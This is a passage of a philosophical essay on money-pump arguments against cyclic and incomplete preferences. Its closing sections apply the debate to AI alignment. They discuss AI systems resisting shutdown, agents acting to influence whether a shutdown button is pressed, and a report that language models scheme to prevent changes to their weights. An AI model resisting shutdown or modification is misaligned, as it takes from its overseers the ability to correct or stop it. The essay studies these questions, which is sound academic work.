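If E occurs, he buys back the second bet tomorrow for 10, which is fair by her new probability. She then gains 4 on the first bet and loses 5 on the second, a net loss of 1. If E doesn't occur, she also loses 1, which is what she paid for the first bet.

Foresight doesn't protect her if the bookmaker adds a tiny reward to each bet and will make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today. Tomorrow she will accept a bet that she now considers bad, and today's bets make things no worse. But she is reasonable to distrust what she will think after being brainwashed. So a sure loss doesn't always show that the attitudes that led to it are flawed.

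Rabinowicz admits the analogy is imperfect, because the woman expects her judgement to get worse, whereas the professor expects to keep the same preferences. Gustafsson's argument also doesn't apply to the woman, since it covers only agents whose preferences stay fixed and who can trust themselves to remain rational.

Rabinowicz also argues that whether a decision is rational depends on what the agent believes and values at the time, not on whether the agent can control later decisions. He compares an agent who lacks this control to a couple who share their property. Suppose the wife prefers C to A and A to B, while the husband prefers B to C. A dealer lets the wife swap A for C, then the husband C for B, and then the wife B for A−. The couple has paid for something it already had, but neither of them has done anything irrational. It would be better if they coordinated and if the professor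 had more self-control, but Rabinowicz thinks rationality requires neither.

The comparison makes it plausible that the professor's *choices* are rational, which Gustafsson accepts given the professor's preferences. It does less to defend the preferences themselves. The couple's cycle combines two people's preferences, so neither person has a cycle we could criticise, whereas the professor has all three preferences himself at the moment he pays. To defend them, Rabinowicz has to rely on the grounds for them, as he does with the ornaments.

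### Where the fault lies

One could also defend the professor as making the best of a bad situation. At the first offer he can't make his later self refuse C, so it makes sense for him to pay. *Money-Pump Arguments* agrees about the choice but says the argument targets the structure of his preferences. He can't count on keeping A, but only because he knows his own cyclic preferences will lead him to accept another contract. The dean hasn't prevented him from keeping it.

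Another possibility is that the series of choices is irrational even though each choice, and each preference behind it, is acceptable. Gustafsson thinks this is impossible. We can't make a whole series of choices at once, so a rule that forbids only the series would never guide anyone's choice at a particular moment. If the rule forbids the choice that would complete the series, that choice is irrational after all.

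The case of the self-torturer casts some doubt on this. Andreou's rule gives him useful guidance because it requires him to stop before the pain becomes terrible, even though it doesn't make any particular advance irrational. But calling the series of choices irrational doesn't help much in the upfront pump, where the professor makes only one choice before the dean leaves.

Another natural objection is that almost nobody will ever face such offers. Levy describes a longstanding complaint that people can avoid the threat of exploitation without removing the irrationality that supposedly causes it. For example, the professor could refuse to meet the dean, and his preferences would still form a cycle.

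Gustafsson replies that his claim is that rationality shouldn't depend on luck, not that cyclic preferences are costly or that money pumps are likely. If two professors have the same preferences and only one of them has a corrupt dean, it would be odd to call only that one irrational. This is plausible, but calling neither irrational would be just as consistent. The comparison supports Gustafsson's conclusion only if the preferences are responsible for the waste, rather than some other premise.

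Some critics of his conclusion also rely on situations that may never arise. *Rational choice* counts the single-minded professor as irrational because of what he would do if the dean arranged the contracts in a particular way, whether or not any dean ever does. The appeal to merely possible situations therefore does not distinguish Ahmed from Gustafsson.

### The premise a non-consequentialist will refuse

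Ahmed objects that a money pump tests a package that includes both the professor's cyclic preferences and his way of choosing between branches of the tree. At the first offer of the upfront pump, the professor compares A− with B as though they were the only possible results. He could instead ask which results are acceptable among all those he can still reach (A, A−, B and C). The uncovered-choice rule excludes A−, so he refuses the offer. He later signs B or C, both of which he finds acceptable, and pays nothing. Ahmed thinks nobody could persuade the professor that this way of choosing is a mistake by his own standards.

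Gustafsson replies that the proof for the upfront pump still applies, because the professor prefers A− to B. But this assumes that his preference between two predicted results should settle the matter, which is what Ahmed denies. Gustafsson also has a version of the pump that avoids this disagreement. Suppose a fair draw will give the professor A, B or C with equal chances, and that he knows what the dean will do:

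1. Before the draw, the dean asks for a small fee. If the professor pays, he keeps whatever he draws and the dean leaves.
2. If he refuses, the dean waits for the draw and then offers him the contract he prefers to the one he has drawn, for a larger fee.

After the draw, he would accept the swap whatever he had drawn. So if he refuses to pay at the start, he still has equal chances of getting A, B or C but pays the larger fee, whereas paying at the start gives him the same chances for the smaller fee. He would have rejected both results in favour of the original draw with no fee, so asking which results are acceptable doesn't help him choose. He prefers the smaller fee, so he pays at the start for a draw he could have had for free.

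The easygoing professor might answer that the later swaps are acceptable, since each gives him a contract he prefers to the one he has drawn. But before the draw, planning to make those swaps means accepting the same chances of the same contracts while ending up with less money. That seems hard to defend if he cares about money.

Both pumps still rely on separability. They assume that the professor will choose between the two remaining contracts as he would if he had started there. The upfront pump assumes this at the last offer, and the other pump assumes it after the draw. Without this assumption, he can decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to it. In the upfront pump, he then turns down C at the end and keeps A. In the other pump, he keeps whatever he draws and pays no fee.

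Anyone who thinks that a choice may depend on an earlier plan, or on options that are no longer available, will reject separability, which some authors call consequentialism. Using the pump against someone who rejects consequentialism in that sense therefore assumes part of what is in dispute. The pump does show that an agent with cyclic preferences who accepts separability and the other premises will waste money by its own standard. This is a more serious problem for the easygoing professor than Hammond's theorem was, but it does not affect a professor who keeps to his plan.

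Still, the critic can offer independent reasons for separability. Gustafsson argues that by the third offer, the options the professor has given up are like a sunk cost. They can't make A any better, and he prefers C. Rabinowicz takes the more moderate view that separability holds only for some agents on some occasions, depending on how far their earlier resolutions influence their later choices. If the professor's resolutions influence him, he can keep A, but this leaves open whether it is rational for him to turn down a contract he prefers because he once decided to.

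## Plans as an escape from exploitation

If "consequentialism" means separability, the professor who plans to refuse every offer and does so is the best candidate for a rational agent who is not a consequentialist. He turns down C at the end because of something he can no longer change, either a plan he made earlier or an option he has since given up. These two reasons need different defences.

### Four ways to deal with the dean

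McClennen calls making a plan and keeping to it "resolute choice". Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, contrast it with myopic choice, which means doing whatever seems best at each moment, and with sophisticated choice, which means predicting one's later choices and treating them as limits on what one can achieve now. A naive agent also makes a plan, but she never asks whether she will stick to it, and she plans again at every step.

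The table shows what the professor ends up with under each way of choosing. In the upfront pump, the dean offers to swap A for A−, then for B, then for C. In the standard pump, he offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A−. The naive professor chooses his plans by the uncovered-choice rule, which excludes an option if another option beats it and everything it beats.

| Way of choosing | Result in the upfront pump | Result in the standard pump |
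|---|---|---|
| Myopic | C | A− |
| Naive | B or C | A, C or A− |
| Sophisticated | A− | C |
| Resolute, with a plan to refuse everything | A | A |

Only the sophisticated professor pays in the upfront pump. The myopic one refuses A− and B, because he prefers A to both, and then takes C. The naive one never plans to end up with A−, so he refuses it too. Foresight protects the professor from the standard pump but costs him money in the upfront pump, so a dean who knows how he chooses can often pick a pump that exploits him, though neither pump works on the resolute professor.

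This doesn't yet show that resolute choice is rational. A man who refused every offer out of habit would be just as safe from exploitation, though he would miss some good offers. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that what we have to give up depends on which way of choosing we consider rational. Those who favour myopic choice must give up the claim that rational agents carry out their plans, while those who favour resolute choice must give up separability. They add that most decision theorists favour sophisticated choice.

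### A rule for the whole series

In her 2024 paper, Thoma describes how the professor can escape exploitation without a plan. She applies the uncovered-choice rule to all the outcomes that were available to him at the start of the series. He must not knowingly end up with an outcome that the rule excludes, and it excludes A− because A covers A−.

In the upfront pump, he therefore refuses the first offer, after which he may take B, take C or keep A. In the standard pump, he may accept swaps until he holds B, but then he has to refuse A−, even though he prefers it to B and those are his only options. If he had started with B and the dean had offered him only A−, he could have accepted. So the rule violates separability and sometimes requires him to choose against his preference.

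Thoma's version requires less of the professor than resolute choice does. If he planned to keep A, resolute choice requires him to turn down C, whereas her version lets him change his mind and take it. He only needs to remember what he could have had. This approach would also help him in the pump with the fair draw, which defeats a professor who considers only the options still open to him. Keeping whatever contract he draws, without paying a fee, is better than either paying at the start or swapping the contract he draws. If this comparison still counts after the draw, he has a reason to keep his contract even though he prefers the dean's offer.

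In 2017, Thoma argued that no rule based only on preferences between outcomes could separate the wasteful result from the harmless ones. In the professor's case, A− and B each beat one option and lose to two, so they look alike. The count is correct, but the uncovered-choice rule distinguishes them by which options they beat. A beats everything that A− beats, whereas B beats C, which neither A nor A− beats.

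Andreou has a different worry about using preferences alone. She thinks that if a person may settle for one option while preferring another, it is ad hoc to forbid a series of choices merely because it leaves him with something he likes less than what he started with. Thoma answers that the uncovered-choice rule already tells the professor to accept a less preferred option when he chooses once from the whole set. This removes the suspicion that she designed the rule just to block money pumps. But in that single choice he can't avoid going against a preference, because for every option there is another he prefers, whereas when he holds B and the dean offers A−, he can avoid it by accepting. So Thoma still needs to explain why A should count once he can no longer have it.

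### Cooperation between successive selves

Resolute choice can also be hard to compute. Backward induction makes large decision trees manageable because we can solve the last choices first and reuse the answers, but this works only if those answers don't depend on the rest of the tree. Comparing every complete plan at the outset may take too long even for medium-sized problems. Jaffray (1998) looks for a computable compromise in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*. He follows McClennen in treating resolute choice as a "cooperative arrangement" between an agent's present and future selves, and sophisticated choice as what those selves do if they don't cooperate.

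One of his examples uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A gambler dislikes betting on a colour when she doesn't know how many balls have it. She can choose between two courses, where the small sums of money are only for illustration:

- She takes a ticket now. It pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. Her chance of the $100 is 1/3 whatever the proportions.
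- She waits for the coin. She can then bet on red for $100, or take $2 plus a $100 bet on black (after heads) or yellow (after tails).

After the toss she would bet on red, because she knows the chance of red is 1/3. Foreseeing this, she takes the ticket, which gives her the same chance and an extra $1. But if she had waited and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, she would have been $1 richer whatever happened. Her preferences contain no cycle, so resolve could also benefit agents without cyclic preferences.

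Jaffray requires each self at least to avoid any step that belongs only to dominated plans. A plan is dominated if another plan does better in some cases and worse in none. This requirement stops money pumps, because an agent who refuses to pay to return to a position she has already been in has the same opportunities and keeps the fee. In the upfront pump, it would rule out A−, and backward induction on the remaining offers would lead the professor to B at no cost. But it doesn't always prevent a dominated result, because steps from different undominated plans can combine into a dominated one.

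To guarantee a good plan, Jaffray's procedure assigns several sets of probabilities to the possible events. For each set, it uses backward induction to find a plan with the highest expected gain. It then works back through the tree, and each self chooses among the surviving plans by her actual preferences. The full procedure needs numerical gains, so it can't rank the professor's contracts, but it shows that plans can still be computed without separability.

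Jaffray also allows for selves whose willingness to cooperate is limited. Each might accept a loss of up to some fixed amount, compared with the best course she could otherwise follow. Suppose that after the coin lands heads, the gambler values the bet on red at $33 and the bet on black, with its $2, at $22. To carry out a plan that is only $1 better, she has to accept what is to her, at that moment, a loss of $11, so the plan fails if her limit is $5.

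### What keeps him to the plan

In the last offer of the upfront pump, the professor also has to give up something he wants, because he holds A and prefers C but has planned to refuse. *Money-Pump Arguments* raises the question of what could keep him to the plan.

The simplest answer is that he acts against his preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. The descriptions of the outcomes should include everything the professor cares about, so if he prefers C overall, nothing remains to weigh against it. When he made the plan, its advantage was that it would save him from A−. But A− is no longer available, and the alternative to keeping A is now C, which he prefers.

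The professor can again reply that his ends are rank and money, so keeping A, which has the higher rank, need not defeat them. This shows at most that he *may* refuse C, but he may not need more than that. The upfront pump forces him to pay only if rationality requires him to take C at the end. If he may keep A, and can trust himself to do so, he has no reason to accept either of the earlier offers. (A more modest policy, on which a plan settles only what his preferences leave open, wouldn't help, because he does prefer C.)

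Alternatively, the professor might change his preferences when he adopts the plan, so that he now ranks A first. Gustafsson replies that if the professor has to replace his cyclic preferences to avoid exploitation, the original ones still seem irrational. Changing them is also an option that belongs in the decision tree, and we can attach a cost to it. If changing his preferences required hypnosis that cost more than the bribe, he would rather pay the dean, but it would then be less obvious that he was wasting his money.

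Thoma's earlier work suggests a better reply to the charge that his original preferences were irrational. If we judge his preferences by his desires for rank and money, those desires may permit more than one ranking of the contracts. He could keep his cycle for most purposes and rank A first while the dean is in the room, and neither ranking would be a mistake. Someone who wants stable dispositions to choose can't use this defence, because changing rankings, or occasionally acting against them, would frustrate that desire.

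A third possibility is that the plan makes him unable to accept C. This is hard to believe, since people who have made up their minds can usually still change them. For this reason, DiGiovanni worries in *Against dynamic consistency* that people overestimate what their intentions can do. Someone who could still decide otherwise doesn't get the benefits of a real commitment. The professor might have a way to bind himself, such as arranging for a colleague to end the meeting, but then a sophisticated professor would use it too.

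The resolute professor should therefore admit that he can accept C and say only that he won't. Gustafsson can't object that this is impossible, because his premise about waste applies only when the agent has an available plan for keeping what he has. Gustafsson defines a plan as available only if the agent could intentionally carry it out.

Perhaps the professor has a second-order preference, a preference about his own preferences or how he acts on them. He might want to be steadfast more than he wants C. Gustafsson objects that decision theory applies to overall preferences, which already include any such wish. Wanting a contract and wanting to be a certain kind of person are different attitudes. But if the wish to be steadfast determines what he signs, then overall he prefers keeping A as planned to taking C, and his second-order preference has become a concern for the plan itself.

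This concern is the most serious candidate, but Gustafsson's main objection is that it makes no sense. The professor's reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and having adopted it isn't itself a reason to follow it. Even when he adopted it, he preferred C to A. Wanting not to be a money pump is no better a reason. Once he holds B in the standard pump, he has already lost the chance to keep A for free, and refusing A− won't bring it back. He would be honouring a sunk cost, like someone who sits through a bad play because the ticket was expensive.

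At the first offer of the upfront pump, the professor hasn't lost anything yet, so a wish not to be exploited could lead him to refuse immediately. Gustafsson answers with backward induction. The dean can no longer exploit him at the later offers, so the wish makes no difference there and he would take B. He therefore knows at the start that he won't keep A, and should regard it as already lost. But this assumes that he can't rationally keep A, which the resolute professor disputes.

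The best reply is that Gustafsson is now criticising what the professor cares about. Gustafsson accepts that his restriction departs from a purely formal decision theory. The restriction also goes beyond instrumental rationality, because a man who minds abandoning his plans serves his own concerns by refusing C. Some concerns with the past are also reasonable. The mother who tossed a coin has a good reason to give Abigail the treat, and Bradley and Stefánsson argue that it is reasonable to care about how chances are distributed as well as who ends up with the goods.

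However, this reply makes the professor a less interesting example, because if he prefers "A, as planned" to "C, against the plan", he simply acts on that preference at the last offer. The reply also doesn't fit the professor in the story, who cares only about rank and salary. He needs one of the other defences, and the most promising is that his desires for rank and salary permit him to keep A.

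### Judging moments or stretches of time

Gustafsson asks what the professor has reason to do at the last offer, while the professor's defenders consider what he does over the whole meeting. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* calls a requirement synchronic if it concerns how things ought to be at a time, and diachronic if it concerns how they ought to be across time. A diachronic requirement is irreducible if someone can violate it without violating any synchronic one.

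Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* argues that all requirements of rationality are synchronic, so the attitudes you ought to have now don't depend directly on the attitudes you had before. Your past can matter only through its effects on your present state of mind. Hedden also argues that you should treat your beliefs about your own past or future attitudes the same way as your beliefs about other people's.

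Hedden's paper is about belief. He imagines a physicist, Fickle Frank, who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. Frank seems irrational, but a conference of physicists who disagree with one another does not. Hedden thinks this is because the physicists have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, they too ought to agree.

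His argument relies partly on puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But we needn't settle this to know what a copy ought to believe, because that depends on her evidence. Something similar seems true of choices. If a copy of the professor stepped out of the machine just as the dean offered him C, it would be odd if he had to work out whether he was the man who had made the plan before he could decide what to do.

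Still, the case for purely synchronic requirements is weaker for choice than for belief. Hedden can explain why rational people have fairly stable beliefs, since he holds that the same evidence requires the same beliefs. But the professor's preferences leave him with three acceptable contracts, and he can lose money by moving between them. *Reasons without Persons*, a review of Hedden's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of a student who wants a bachelor's degree. Several subjects might suit her equally well, but she has to choose one and stay committed to it, because she would never graduate if she changed every term.

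Hedden's view also seems a bigger problem for McClennen than for Thoma. The professor's plan is an attitude he had earlier, so on Hedden's view it has no direct authority over him now. Accepting C while still intending to refuse it would be incoherent, but he can avoid the incoherence by dropping the intention. By contrast, the fact that he could have kept A for free isn't a past attitude. If he remembers it, it is among his present beliefs, and he could be synchronically required to take it into account. Thoma treats the view that all requirements are synchronic as the only obstacle to her solution, but separability is arguably the more important one, because she needs an option he has lost to affect his choice between the options he still has.

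Thoma can accept Gustafsson's related principle that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are at fault. In the standard pump, the professor's last choice, swapping B for A−, is irrational because he could have kept A. The same swap would be fine if he had started with B.

Andreou has to reject the principle in the case of the self-torturer, who she thinks can go wrong over the whole series without going wrong at any particular step. This seems less strange when compared with leaving a party. No particular minute is the last reasonable one to leave, but someone who resolves to leave at a reasonable hour can still get home in good time.

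Judging rationality only moment by moment would also weaken the money pump argument. Hedden has to answer a similar argument about belief, on which people who violate the usual rule for updating on evidence are irrational because someone can exploit them over time. In the upfront pump, the sophisticated professor's payment looks wasteful only in comparison with refusing three times. Gustafsson can repeat that the fault lies in the professor's preferences, which the professor has at every moment of the meeting. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that the professor could have refused all three times. To show that doing so would have been irrational, Gustafsson needs separability again.

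## Incomplete preferences and the case of AI agents

The professor can rank any two of his contracts. Other people have some pairs of options that they neither rank nor count as equal. If such a person's preferences contain no cycle, she can always pick a maximal option, so choosing is easier for her than for the professor. But expected utility theory requires complete preferences, so she too is irrational by its standard.

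### An apple, an orange and a bruised apple

Suppose a shopper has a gap between an apple (A) and an orange (B). Let A− be the same apple with a small bruise. She prefers A to A−, but also has a gap between A− and B.

Her strict preferences are transitive, since she has only one, but the relation "is not preferred to" is not transitive. She doesn't prefer A to B or B to A−, yet she does prefer A to A−. For the same reason, no utility function can represent her preferences by treating gaps as ties. It would have to give A and B the same number, and B and A− the same number, so A and A− would also have the same number, even though she prefers the unbruised apple. John Wentworth and David Lorell make this point with pizza toppings in *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on whether capable systems must have complete preferences.

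We could make completeness true by definition. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) recounts that Savage found it difficult to distinguish indifference from incompleteness and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". That relation is always complete, because nobody can strictly prefer each of two options to the other. But this doesn't solve the problem, because the shopper now violates transitivity instead, and the money pump against cyclic preferences doesn't apply to her.

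Forcing her to choose doesn't reveal a hidden ranking either. She might take the orange over A on one day and A− over the orange on another. Together with her preference for A over A−, these choices look just like the professor's cycle, although she has no cyclic preferences. *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses incomplete preferences to explain several apparent anomalies in people's behaviour, including their tendency to stay with the status quo. The shopper may keep whichever fruit she already has without preferring it to the other.

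The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, even as a standard for rational people. One worry is that it demands too much of finite minds. Gustafsson partly answers this in *Money-Pump Arguments* by comparing a person to a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but can work out any sum on request. Similarly, completeness requires only that you would arrive at a ranking if you compared the options. This explains how people can have complete preferences over pairs they have never considered, but the shopper has compared the apple with the orange and still has no ranking.

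### From a possible loss to a forced one

A trader offers the shopper the orange for her apple. She knows that if she accepts, he will then offer her the bruised apple for the orange. She prefers neither the orange nor the bruised apple to the other, so she may accept the second offer. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with the bruised apple when she could have kept her original one.

However, her preferences don't force her to do this. She may refuse the first offer, or accept it and keep the orange, so the trader risks merely swapping an orange for an apple. In the upfront pump, by contrast, the professor's preferences required him to pay, given the other premises.

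Gustafsson nevertheless thinks that the shopper makes a mistake if she accepts the first offer. His argument has five steps:

1. Accepting both offers is irrational, because it leaves her with A− when she could have kept A.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second swap is not irrational. By separability, only B and A− matter at that point, and she prefers neither.
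4. So if she makes both swaps, the first one is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So the first swap is irrational even if she would go on to keep the orange.

A rational shopper would therefore keep her apple. This precaution protects her from the trader's first scheme, but Gustafsson uses it to build a pump that does force her to pay. Let A−− be an apple with two bruises and B− a slightly dry orange, and suppose she has a gap between every apple and every orange. (Gustafsson assumes that if a gap survives making one option slightly worse, it should also survive making the other slightly worse.) The trader makes up to four offers for her apple and leaves as soon as she accepts one. The table works backwards:

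| Offer for A | What refusing could lead to | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth: B− | A | Either |
| Third: B | A or B− | Accepts, because refusing could leave her with a worse orange and can't lead to anything she prefers to B |
| Second: A−− | B | Either |
| First: A− | A−− or B | Accepts, because refusing could leave her with a worse apple and can't lead to anything she prefers to A− |

She takes the bruised apple immediately, although she could have kept the good one by refusing four times. If the premises are true, she wastes something by her own standard, just as the professor did.

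The last step of the argument for precaution is hard to accept when the shopper knows what she will do. Suppose she always keeps what she has unless she prefers the alternative. She can then swap her apple for the orange, certain that she won't go on to take the bruised apple. Gustafsson admits that forbidding this swap may seem puzzling. He replies that the argument makes no assumptions about her beliefs, and that her habit would block the argument only if departing from the habit were irrational, which separability excludes.

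### A rule that remembers what was available

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a rule that would make the departure irrational. It builds on strong maximality, a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Strong maximality excludes every option to which the agent prefers another. It then excludes any option that she considers exactly as good as one already excluded, and so on until there is nothing more to exclude.

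Petersen's version for a series of choices is called Dynamic Strong Maximality. An agent may follow a plan at a given point if and only if:

1. the plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and
2. no other such plan strictly dominated it at an earlier point.

At the start of the trader's first scheme, the shopper can plan to end up with A, B or A−. The rule excludes A−, because she prefers A. She may keep the apple or swap it for the orange. If she swaps, B and A− both satisfy the first condition at the second offer, but A− fails the second condition, so she keeps the orange.

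The rule also protects her from the four-offer pump. Of the five possible results, only A and B are acceptable at the start. She refuses A− and A−−, and may then take the orange, B. If she refuses B too, she must also refuse the dry orange, since she could have had a better one. She always ends up with A or B and never pays.

Petersen proves that in a series of choices without chance events, an agent who follows this rule can reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start and no others. He also extends the result to choices under uncertainty.

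Like Thoma's rule for the whole series, Petersen's rule violates separability, because the shopper has to refuse A− only if she gave up A earlier. But the violation is milder than the professor's. To keep A in the upfront pump, he has to turn down a contract he prefers, while Petersen's rule applies only when the agent has no preference between the options.

Gustafsson can still say that the lost apple is a sunk cost and gives her no reason to favour the orange over A−. This is a fair challenge, because his argument for precaution still works if she is merely *allowed* to keep the orange. To block that argument, she has to say that taking A− would be a mistake, or reject the claim that the first swap is irrational whatever she does later. She has some basis for calling it a mistake, since she knows that she could have had a better apple and she can avoid the waste without giving up anything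 she prefers. I find this more plausible than concluding that she must rank apples against oranges.

Petersen's results cover only agents whose preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no chain of weak preferences leads back to its start through a strict one. The professor fails this condition, and so does the coffee drinker who cares only about taste, even though her preferences look harmless. Strong maximality rules out one lump of sugar because she prefers three to one, then two lumps because they tie with one, and finally three because they tie with two, so no coffee is acceptable. Bradley shows that strong maximality always leaves something to choose exactly when preferences are Suzumura consistent.

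Gaps in preferences also cause trouble under risk. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, imagines a consumer who has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping what she has and trading two apples for four oranges. She can toss a fair coin to decide which trade she makes. On average she gains one apple and one orange, and she would certainly prefer that bundle to what she has. Theories that represent incomplete preferences by sets of utility functions tend to recommend the toss. But she will end up with the result of one trade, and she prefers neither result to what she has. Preferring the toss therefore violates the principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance, that you should prefer one lottery to another only if you prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

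Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom, given a rich enough set of options with gaps and some other plausible assumptions, and he explores a theory that gives up independence. So someone who defends gaps may have to give up one of two attractive principles, even if no trader can exploit her.

### Why researchers on AI care about the shopper

Arguments like Gustafsson's also appear in work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Some writers reasoned that a highly capable system wouldn't let others exploit it, that only expected utility maximisers are safe from exploitation, and that capable systems would therefore maximise expected utility. The worry is that such a system would resist being switched off if shutdown lowered its expected utility.

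The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the claim that an agent must maximise to avoid exploitation, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees with him. An agent with incomplete preferences can escape the money pump by never accepting an offer it likes less than an option it previously turned down. Petersen's rule makes this idea precise. *Beyond Preferences* concludes that rational agents need not be representable as expected utility maximisers. It adds that even if the arguments for maximising succeeded, coherence alone would tell us little about an agent.

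Thornley also proposes building agents with gaps between courses of events that differ in when shutdown happens. If a system with complete preferences is indifferent between shutting down on Monday with ten tasks done and shutting down on Tuesday with ten tasks done, it must prefer Tuesday with eleven tasks to Monday with ten, so it has a reason to delay shutdown. A gap can remain after one option improves slightly, as the shopper's gap remains despite a bruise. An agent with these gaps could still prefer eleven tasks to ten for any given shutdown time.

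Wentworth and Lorell expect the gaps to disappear. In *Why Not Subagents?* they argue that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves in advance to choices that complete those preferences. To see why, suppose a system prefers pepperoni to mushroom pizza but has a gap between anchovy and each of them. There is an even chance that it will get mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, or get anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. It has four plans:

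| Plan | Result | A complete ranking that gives the same choices |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Mushroom or anchovy | None that puts pepperoni above mushroom |
| Accept both | Anchovy or pepperoni | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |
| Accept only anchovy | Anchovy for certain | Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |
| Accept only pepperoni | Mushroom or pepperoni | Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |

A system that swaps only for something it prefers will refuse both swaps. It would do better to commit to accepting both, which gives it the same chance of anchovy and replaces mushroom with pepperoni. It would then act as though it ranked all three pizzas.

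Thornley replied that this argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted rule on which the system vetoes any swap it doesn't positively prefer. A system that compares whole plans would rule out refusing both swaps and could choose any of the other three plans, without first completing its preferences. Still, Wentworth and Lorell's view is partly right, because the table shows that each of the remaining plans is best on some complete ranking.

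### Do the gaps survive?

Wentworth pressed this point in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He suspected that Petersen's rule only moves the completion of preferences to the start, when the agent picks a plan, and that from then on the agent behaves as though its preferences were complete. For shutting a system down, he cared about what the system would do, not which other plans it had considered acceptable.

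Petersen answered that a single series of choices doesn't reveal a ranking. If the shopper can choose among the apple (A), the bruised apple (A−) and the orange (B), she may take A or B. If we describe her as indifferent between A and B, then, since she prefers A to A−, we must predict that she will always take B when offered only B and A−. But she may take A−, so no complete ranking correctly predicts her choices from both sets.

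He also considers an agent that discovers new options along the way. Its past choices can then rule out one of two options that it can't rank, but only to a limited extent. For example, if apples are comparable only with apples and oranges only with oranges, the agent is always free to choose either the best apple or the best orange.

Another commenter raised a harder problem, in which the agent starts with the bruised apple (A−) and can swap it for the orange (B), then swap the orange for the good apple (A). An agent that never swaps across a preferential gap will keep A− and miss a guaranteed improvement. Petersen's rule allows the agent to end up with A or B but not A−, so it has to make the first swap. In the shutdown case, crossing a gap could mean acting to influence whether someone presses the button. The features that stop an agent from missing improvements may therefore undermine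 the behaviour that Thornley wants.

Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal contains further requirements on how the agent treats the button. But he acknowledged that he hadn't yet worked out how an agent would behave if it satisfied all of them together with his own rule. His theorems show that gaps needn't make an agent exploitable, but they don't show that an agent with gaps will let people switch it off.

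The distinction between having complete preferences and behaving as if one had them was still disputed in August 2026. In an exchange under *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, DiGiovanni objected that a result about how we can represent an agent's behaviour doesn't establish whether the agent should have complete preferences when it compares its options. This seems right for a theory of rationality, though the representation may be enough for an engineer who only needs to predict one system in one situation.

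### What training produces

We can't predict from these arguments what kind of agent a developer will get. Even if rationality required complete preferences, training might produce systems without them. *Beyond Preferences* notes that many deployed systems, such as those trained by deep reinforcement learning, are so approximate that expected utility theory can't fully describe them. And if rationality permits gaps in an agent's preferences, training might still remove them, perhaps because a system with a single scale of value is simpler to build.

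*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers usually collect data on human preferences by making people choose between two alternatives, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. People who can't compare them may then appear less rational than they are, as the shopper did when her forced choices looked like a cycle. The paper argues that models of AI assistance should stop assuming that preferences are complete when people have several competing utilities, and should represent what they value by a list of numbers instead of one. This is a reason for an assistant to represent gaps in human preferences, whether or not its own preferences have any.

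The forum essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* asks why language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights, as a textbook utility maximiser (a von Neumann-Morgenstern, or VNM, agent) might. Perhaps any sufficiently capable mind would come to act this way, or perhaps the models are imitating what people have written about AI, in which case different predictions could have led to different behaviour. The essay also suggests that a mind may be able to develop in other stable ways, possibly as an economy does. An economy can become better at achieving things without a fixed utility function, since its members have different goals and gain or lose influence over time. The essay describes the analogy as only suggestive, because nobody has a mathematical account of how an economy keeps itself intact.

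In the comments, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes proposed asking what a system cares about instead of whether it fits the axioms. A system might care about the distant future, but also about following norms or being helpful now. He sees no good argument that concern for the distant future must displace the others as the system becomes more intelligent. However, he expects systems that care only about the distant future to have more influence over it, other things being equal, so competition could favour them even if rationality doesn't.
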